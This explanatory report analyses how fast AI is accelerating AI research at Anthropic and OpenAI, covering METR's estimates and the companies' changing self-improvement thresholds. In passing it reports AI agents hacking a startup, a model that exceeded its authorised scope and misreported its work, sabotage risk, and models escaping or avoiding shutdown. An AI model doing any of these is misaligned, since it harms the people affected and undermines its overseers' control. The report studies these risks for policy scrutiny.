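OpenAI, which announced its "research intern" in September 2026, reports that its agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, but over half of those successes needed human intervention. The agents therefore completed fewer than 18% of these tasks without help. That rate would be far too low for a researcher working alone, but a company can still gain a lot from the agents if its staff can quickly spot and correct failures.

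OpenAI's use of agents is also growing quickly. dprkay estimates from a graph published by OpenAI that the researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. If that estimate is based on customer prices, OpenAI's own cost may be only a tenth as much. Like the hours that agents run, this spending does not measure progress.

### Twelve times as productive

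Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR's figure of 1.9. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

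The two figures may still be compatible. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double a company's progress. Progress comes from growth in training compute, C, and from better algorithms, S, so its total rate is C + S. If the total doubles and C stays the same, algorithms have to supply the rest:

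2(C + S) − C = C + 2S

This is 2 + C/S times the old rate of algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast if computing power and algorithms used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Cotra next allows for the computing power that experiments need. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. She guesses that researchers would by now need a gain of about 10 times, close to the 12 times that staff report.

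That agreement depends on Cotra's model. The rule Kwa used applies to the pace of progress as a whole, so researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive to double it. A 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress almost four times as fast (12^0.55), which is above METR's range. Under Cotra's first two steps, with computing power and algorithms contributing equally, the same gain would make progress about 2.2 times as fast. We can't use the polls to confirm METR's estimate unless we already know which model of research is right.

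Gains estimated from measured output are smaller than those reported in the polls. Kwa's simplest estimate, based on how much code Anthropic's staff merged, was a gain of about 2.8 times, though it counts only gains from coding.

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, recounts a 2025 METR trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster. The trial shows that feeling faster is poor evidence of working faster. We can infer little from it about the size of the gain at Anthropic today, because the tools have improved greatly since then and the developers were not AI researchers.

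METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but considered the data too compromised to be reliable. Some posts reported that the new trial found an 18% gain, but Bowley objects that METR did not claim this. The data were compromised partly because developers relied on AI so much that they refused to join the group working without it. If the people who gain most are the most likely to refuse, the remaining data will understate the gain. A company could run a similar trial on its own staff, but it would face the same problem and would have to slow down part of its research.

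Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) reported in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind. An early look at people's public output suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. METR (2026) had similar doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

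### Objections to METR's estimate

Toby Ord argues that METR's graph shows a jump as well as a change of slope. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain in ability. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that progress became only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that gain. If AI caused 80% of the rise, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

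dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. With the new slope starting ten weeks later, to give staff time to make use of Mythos, the factor was 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old speed. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this. A company's computing power can grow at a steady average rate even if a single model gets an unusually large share of it.

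METR had an answer to a simpler version of the objection, in which there was a jump but no change of slope. Mowshowitz says that reading was defensible with only public models, but the unreleased models rule it out. However, there are few unreleased models, and dprkay thinks two of them may be variants of public models. If so, they add less new information than the same number of unrelated models would. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris instead replies to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact.

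Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's rate did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, and AI assistance need not have contributed much.

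The catch-up account is a serious alternative because it explains why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up but offers another possible explanation, that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His check addresses whether Anthropic sped up, but it can't show that AI was the reason, which is the main point on which the catch-up account differs from METR's.

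METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate were 18 points a year rather than 15, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. In nostalgebraist's comparison, Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI when neither had yet sped up, which is some reason to doubt that its early growth was unusually slow. But both companies might have been slow by later standards.

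The index's focus on easily graded tasks could make the estimate too high, but METR replies that it can also make the estimate too low. AI's scores in mathematics are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A benchmark can't measure such gains once models answer nearly all of its questions correctly. METR lists this issue among the reasons its estimate could be too high or too low.

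The redactions are a bigger problem for the 80% than for the 1.9, because outsiders can partly check the 1.9 against public scores but have to take the 80% largely on trust. McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

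### Whether the pace is still rising

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, before METR's report came out, that AI progress had not kept accelerating, as it would in a runaway. nostalgebraist reads the public index similarly. The leading model's score has risen at a roughly constant rate since 2024, and Anthropic's progress looks steady before and after its change in speed.

The newest evidence, however, slightly favors a rising pace. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times, and METR estimated 1.9 times. These figures are weak evidence of a rising pace, because the first is only a lower limit and the last uses data from models that the others left out. The forecasters who expected little speed-up have revised their views the most.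 Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

AI's contribution could also keep growing while the pace of progress stayed steady. By Cotra's reasoning, AI has to supply a growing share of the labour just to keep progress at twice its former speed, because the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. If Naam is right, a developer has a better case that its self-improvement loop is not running away, but the developer also depends more each month on the models it would need to show are harmless.

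## How Anthropic has worded the claim, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, describes the abilities that would require the company to add safeguards. Anthropic has redefined the ability relevant to self-improvement several times. It was first a model's capacity to copy itself, then the ability to do a junior researcher's work, and is now mainly a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this last threshold, but said that its newest released model had not.

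### A model that copies itself

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, with stricter requirements at each higher level. Anthropic's main concern about autonomy was replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers and keeps running there without human help. Replication covers much of the unauthorised scenario, but not the step where the model improves itself.

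In a log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) describes the benchmark for autonomy as tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such tasks belong at (a) on the ladder, since even the longest is much shorter than the several-day experiment at (b). This level was easy to rule out in 2023, because models still failed many tasks that took a person only minutes. But ruling it out gave little information about the developer-led scenario, since a model that can't survive on a rented server may still be able to write a company's training code.

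When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it admitted several shortfalls. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the policy's "6x scaling buffer", a margin to allow for larger models. It could not predict that margin with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is plausible for models so far below the threshold. Close to a threshold, the same gaps would undermine premise 4, that the tests drew out the model's full ability, and premise 5, that the result stays true until the next assessment.

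### The work of a junior researcher

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, introduced a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, or if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

Automating an entry-level researcher's work is level (c). Dramatic acceleration describes how fast a company's models improve, not what one model can do, so it isn't a level on the ladder. A company might achieve it with a model at (b) by running enough copies under good supervision, and might fail to achieve it with a model at (d) if it had few chips.

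In March 2025 Anthropic made these two conditions separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 for the automation of entry-level research and AI R&D-5 for dramatic acceleration. The numbering implies that a model would replace junior researchers before it greatly sped up research, but a company's research can speed up a great deal while people still direct it.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to keep a model's existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A developer who can show this has shown that the model is below the thresholds, with a margin of safety. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them.

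In 2025, Anthropic concluded from internal evidence that Claude Opus 4's research ability had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It also published a separate report on how its models would behave, which assessed the risk that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, would sabotage the work of Anthropic or its customers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was "very low but not negligible".

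Anthropic was less confident when it released Claude Opus 4.5. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), it already knew that future models would be close to the AI R&D-4 threshold. It therefore promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely on the rule-out alone.

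In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold either. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Most of its autonomy tests were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff.

One advantage of the survey over a test was that it allowed for some progress after the assessment, because it asked what the model could do within three months. But that required the staff to make a forecast. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, which METR covered in an updated review.

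Anthropic reached the same verdict for Opus 4.6 as for Opus 4, but with weaker support from tests. The judgement of people who use a model every day is evidence, particularly about research, where they want the model to succeed. But the judgement of 16 employees of the company making the claim is a poor replacement for a test that outsiders could repeat.

### A doubling in the speed of progress

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and dropped an earlier commitment to pause. The threshold for AI research now referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

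Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the speed at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic explained that it meant the speed of improvement. It said that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but the two readings differ considerably. Under the rule that Kwa took from Greenblatt, doubling researchers' productivity makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

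Anthropic has since added more detail. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the wording in force in November 2026, which gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for it to "observe or expect" two years of progress at a baseline rate within one year. This counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

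| Version | What would cross the threshold | Level on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomous replication, with a benchmark of tasks of two to eight hours | (a), plus skills outside research |
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher, or dramatic acceleration | (c), or a speed with no level |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions as separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | (c) for AI R&D-4, none for AI R&D-5 |
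| February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | None |
| November 2026 | Replacing all researchers and engineers, or an observed or expected doubling against a baseline | (e), or a speed with no level |

The ability that Anthropic needs its models to lack has therefore risen from (a) to (c) to (e). A critic could say that Anthropic moved the threshold whenever its models came close, and the timing in February 2026 supports that suspicion. In Anthropic's defence, a model that can do a junior researcher's job is not dangerous in itself, and speed is closer to what people fear about self-improvement. Measuring speed also covers the whole company, unlike testing a single model. Anthropic declared the new threshold met within nine months, so it was not out of reach.

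However, the new threshold does not cover a model that can do everything a junior researcher does unless the company's progress has also doubled. Such a model would have crossed the old threshold, and it could still sabotage the experiments it ran.

### The August 2026 risk report

By the summer of 2026, test scores could offer little support for the claim that a model was unable to automate AI research. Claude Mythos Preview had already done far better than Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code. Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer registered gains in capability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which summarised the August risk report.

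Anthropic instead based its rule-out on speed. It stated in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Zinner quotes its finding that leading indicators, which change before benchmark scores do, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that other causes had produced the 2025 speedup, but it also believed that its models had become a key reason the faster trends continued.

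The scores were rising faster than linearly. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, notes that Anthropic showed this and still concluded that growth fell short of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Both can be true, because a curve can bend upwards well before its slope doubles. But a conclusion of this kind depends on how much the curve has bent, so a few new scores can change it.

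Anthropic stated this conclusion less firmly than earlier ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous systems. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes that change to recent cybersecurity incidents and not to research ability. The report also discussed Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release. This makes the report more useful than a system card for judging self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

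METR checked the section on automated research with access to an unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The models could have crossed the threshold and still posed a low risk because METR treats it as an early warning, which a company would be expected to cross some time before the danger becomes severe.

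METR had calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report, which differs from 2 by far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. Whether Anthropic announced a rule-out in August therefore depended on how it chose to treat that uncertainty.

### From rule-out to "met"

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of speed attributable to AI. Mowshowitz reports that the same card gave an estimated acceleration of at least 1.5 times. That estimate alone could not rule out a doubling, because "at least 1.5" is compatible with 2 or even 3, so the conclusion had to rest on doubts about whether the acceleration would last or whether AI had caused it.

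In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by a factor of about 1.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and nobody would expect one of them to be the main cause of that speedup. By this point, the estimate in a system card described Anthropic's overall progress more than the model itself.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it revised its account in a series of filings to the US securities regulator. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A developer that notices an acceleration only afterwards may issue a rule-out based on speed that is already false.

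On 5 November, METR published its finding that progress had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the finding with the wording of Anthropic's policy and wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". This was her own reading, and METR had not declared the threshold crossed.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, responded to METR's report the same day. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was "hard to say exactly". He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at the company and where it stood against its responsible scaling policy.

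Anthropic answered sooner, stating in another filing on 10 November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic also removed the earlier filing's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The fuller analysis that McCandlish promised does not seem to have appeared by early December.

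Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 one day before that filing. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers.

The card and the filing are consistent, since the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's future progress. But they support very different safety claims. The developer-led scenario turns on the company's progress, so a reader who saw only the card would get a more reassuring picture than Anthropic's own forecast justified. The statement about replacing all researchers also rules out only level (e). A model could fall well short of that and still be able to choose and carry out a research programme, which is level (d).

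The threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests. The policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own.

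### How much depends on the baseline

Anthropic has used more than one baseline for the doubling. In version 3.0, the baseline was average progress from 2018 to 2024. Under the November 2026 wording, Anthropic considers both the speed it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.

METR's main calculation started from the period March 2024 to October 2025. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also made a simpler comparison, writing that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year appeared to equal its progress between October 2023 and October 2025. That matches the phrase "two years of progress in one" almost exactly, but those may not be the right two years under the policy.

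Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 15 a year earlier in the trend. A gain of 29 is a doubling only if the baseline is 14.5 points a year or less. If scores had risen by 20 points a year during the fastest extended period without much help from AI, Anthropic would have needed 40 points a year to double that rate.

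If the 2025 speedup had causes other than AI, as Anthropic believed in August, part of that faster period could count as progress without AI. That would raise the baseline and make the current acceleration look smaller. Whether a few months count as "extended" is a matter of judgement.

### How much has to come from AI

A strict reader might require AI alone to double the speed. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the rise, so a total speedup of 1.9x would mean about 1.7x from AI alone. For AI alone to reach 2x, the total would have to reach 2.25x, or 3x if AI accounted for only half of the rise.

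The November wording was looser, requiring only that total speed double and that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. METR's 80% clearly meets this standard, and 50% probably would too. Under the strict version, METR's figures would mean that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but Cotra, who read the same report alongside the policy, concluded that it had.

This also explains why the Opus 5.5 card and Cotra's reading differ so much after only six weeks. New data raised the estimate, but much of the difference comes from what each side counts as a doubling caused by AI. A system card or risk report can settle the disagreement only if it gives both the total speed and AI's share of it.

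### How long it has to last

A single good year can look like a doubling in the pace of progress. If capability normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large training run adds another 14, the gain that year is 29 points, almost two years' worth, but the next year it is 15 again. Toby Ord makes a similar objection to METR's result, attributing part of the rise to a jump at Claude Mythos.

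Anthropic's condition that continuing the trend should bring even greater acceleration is meant to exclude one-off jumps. A feedback loop would meet the condition if each improvement made the next one easier, but the evidence does not yet establish that the loop at Anthropic is strong enough. According to ETV Bharat, METR said it had seen no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, but that its view had changed during the assessment and it might have missed some. The absence of a bottleneck makes further acceleration more likely, but does not show that it will happen.

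Requiring a long record of faster progress would make the measurement more reliable but delay the warning. If Anthropic waited for a full year at double speed, it would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after two years' worth of progress. Anthropic avoids that delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

The word "expect" probably decided the outcome. METR's central measurement of 1.9 is just below 2, even ignoring AI's share and the risk of a one-off jump, although its upper estimate is well above 2. Anthropic did not have to resolve that uncertainty, because it based its determination on forecasts. But outsiders cannot check those forecasts. Anthropic had METR redact forecasts for future models, and Zinner points out that the filing does not state which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

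The determination is still somewhat more credible than a rule-out would be with equally little public evidence, because it draws attention to safety work that Anthropic has not finished. But fast progress may also appeal to investors, and Anthropic used the same amendment to set the price range for an offering worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

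### What Anthropic still claims its models cannot do

On 30 November, after the shares had begun trading, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development. He wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor, but that this could change "in the near future" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). This is an inability claim at level (e), and he explicitly warned that it may soon stop being true. The claim does not cover how much AI can speed up people who are building the successor, which the determination 20 days earlier addressed.

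Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can verify the new one. The objection is reasonable, but the delay at least suggests that Anthropic no longer considers its models' remaining limits enough reason to continue as before.

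## How OpenAI has worded the claim, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI makes its claims about self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for setting capability thresholds and the matching safeguards. Like Anthropic, it first treated self-improvement as part of a model's ability to act alone and later gave it a separate threshold. OpenAI judged that every model it released up to GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, was below that threshold, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, had reached it.

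### From "model autonomy" to a separate category

OpenAI (2023) introduced the framework on 18 December 2023 as a "living document" that it would revise as it learned more. The framework initially placed self-improvement under "model autonomy", along with the ability to pursue long tasks without direction, survive and replicate. OpenAI also warned that a burst of capability gains might come too fast for people to react.

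That warning is about speed, but autonomy is an ability of a single model, so one rating for autonomy could not cover both dangers.

On 15 April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI separated AI self-improvement from long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. Self-improvement is one of three "tracked categories", along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and tests each major release. OpenAI defines self-improvement as the ability to accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability. It explained that self-improvement carries the distinct risk of a rapid acceleration in capabilities that would be hard to track. It moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to "research categories", which have no thresholds yet because OpenAI considered their threat models too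 immature.

This change fits the developer-led scenario better than the unauthorised one. A model that improves itself without permission also has to escape, find resources and avoid shutdown, and since April 2025 those abilities alone have not been enough to meet a threshold. However, OpenAI said it might later make autonomous replication a tracked category.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk, leaving only "high" and "critical". In the same revision, OpenAI acknowledged that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy, and that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on instead.

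### The High and Critical thresholds

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI measures this against what those researchers could do in 2024.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). OpenAI would have to keep up that pace for several months.

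| Threshold | What OpenAI measures | Level on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model's effect on the company's researchers | About (c), though a model at (b) might reach it |
| Critical, leading indicator | The model's ability | (f) |
| Critical, lagging indicator | The speed of progress | None |

High is hard to place because it describes a model's impact rather than its ability or speed. The closest level is (c), because a mid-career engineer is more skilled at building things than a junior researcher, but an assistant does not choose the research programme. A model at (b) might have the same impact if each researcher could direct enough copies of it.

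The two indicators for Critical do not cover every case of fully automated research. Full automation is level (e), but the leading indicator requires a superhuman researcher, which is level (f). If a model could replace OpenAI's whole research team but was no better than the people it replaced, and a shortage of chips held progress to three times its 2024 speed, OpenAI would have fully automated its research without meeting either indicator. Level (d), at which a model can choose and carry out its own research programme, has no separate threshold either.

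By Greenblatt's rule, an assistant that doubled each researcher's output would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, so High corresponds to a smaller acceleration than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Researchers would have to be about 19 times as productive to make progress five times as fast with no extra chips. METR estimates a speedup of about 2 for Anthropic. If that estimate applied to OpenAI, it would be well past High and well short of Critical.

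### What each threshold requires

The only safeguard that OpenAI's framework lists specifically for High self-improvement is a required standard of security controls, mainly to protect the model from theft. For High cybersecurity, the framework also lists safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Their absence from the self-improvement requirements is odd, because a misaligned model doing research inside the company is one of the main dangers of self-improvement. The framework partly makes up for this by requiring any system at High to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risk before deployment, and by treating a misaligned model as one of the two main sources of risk, along with malicious users.

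At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Its one exception to its usual standards is that it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It may do this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI announces it. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

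The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High threshold was not too high, because models below it "aren't scary in this category". That is reasonable if the fear is a large acceleration of AI research, but less convincing if the fear is sabotage, which needs less research ability.

The Critical threshold has drawn stronger objections. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that the lagging indicator would let about three years of progress at the 2024 pace accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. At five times that pace, this would take a little over seven months, which is a fair reading of "several months". The post also objects that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months", so two people with the same data could disagree about whether the company had crossed the line.

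The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. If the horizon was one working week in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach two months in about August 2027. An outside measurement would be harder for OpenAI to reinterpret, but METR already struggles to measure horizons of a few days.

In August 2026, after its agents hacked the startup Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, it still rated self-improvement as High or Critical.

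### The rule-outs from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI starts each assessment with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. If no test crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is below High. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

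Under this process, OpenAI ruled out High capability in self-improvement for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Its tests included the public benchmarks MLE-Bench and PaperBench, and two that OpenAI built from its own work. In OpenAI PRs, a model has to reproduce code changes made by the company's staff. In OPQA, it has to diagnose problems that delayed OpenAI's projects.

The two internal tests are closer than the public ones to what the High threshold describes, which is helping OpenAI's researchers. Failing OpenAI PRs is clearer evidence of inability than failing OPQA, because the company's engineers have already done every task in OpenAI PRs. OPQA's problems delayed skilled people, so a good mid-career engineer might fail many of them too. None of the four tests directly measures how much a model speeds up the researchers who use it.

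OpenAI worded these self-improvement rule-outs more firmly than its claims about other dangers. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. For self-improvement, it wrote, "None of them reach our High threshold". A month later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and it acted on that danger because it could not exclude it. An inability argument needs the same burden of proof, with the danger assumed until evidence rules it out. Stating that no model reaches a threshold is a stronger claim than stating that a danger cannot be ruled out, so it needs stronger evidence.

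The framework itself gives a reason for caution about such statements, because OpenAI regards any single attempt to draw out a model's ability as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. A score below the indicative threshold therefore shows only that testers did not reach it. OpenAI needs a further argument to show that its researchers could not.

OpenAI also relied largely on its own evaluations to rule out these capabilities. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without external evaluators. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol covered only full automation of AI research, which is far above OpenAI's High threshold.

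By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's language suggested that the rule-outs would not last. In its August announcement about cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it had written the first framework well before models approached "AI self-improvement capabilities at this level". It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September without a High rating for self-improvement, and announced its automated research intern the same month. The two are compatible, because an intern that needs direction is not a highly capable mid-career engineer. But the threshold measures impact, and many interns per researcher might have a similar impact.

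### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement and that Sol did not. It rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical capabilities.

OpenAI described Astra as the first model with this rating that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an earlier internal model had reached High. OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, but for a different reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well that model stayed within its authorised scope and how it told users about its work.

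Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High when it could have avoided the question. He also noticed that OpenAI edited the self-improvement passage on launch day. In his paraphrase, the passage went from suggesting that something was coming to suggesting that it might someday happen, though he thought the difference was small.

### Five tests in two stages

Mowshowitz lists five tests in the self-improvement part of the card. OpenAI calls two of them "Initial Stage" evaluations and three "Secondary Stage", which suggests a first screen followed by more demanding tests.

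| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Use code and logs to find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
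| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Use further training to improve an existing language model on a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train and refine a model on competition data, then make predictions on examples it has not seen |

In the last test, OpenAI ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions. These five tests include only one of the four older ones, a revised MLE-Bench, although the debugging test resembles OPQA.

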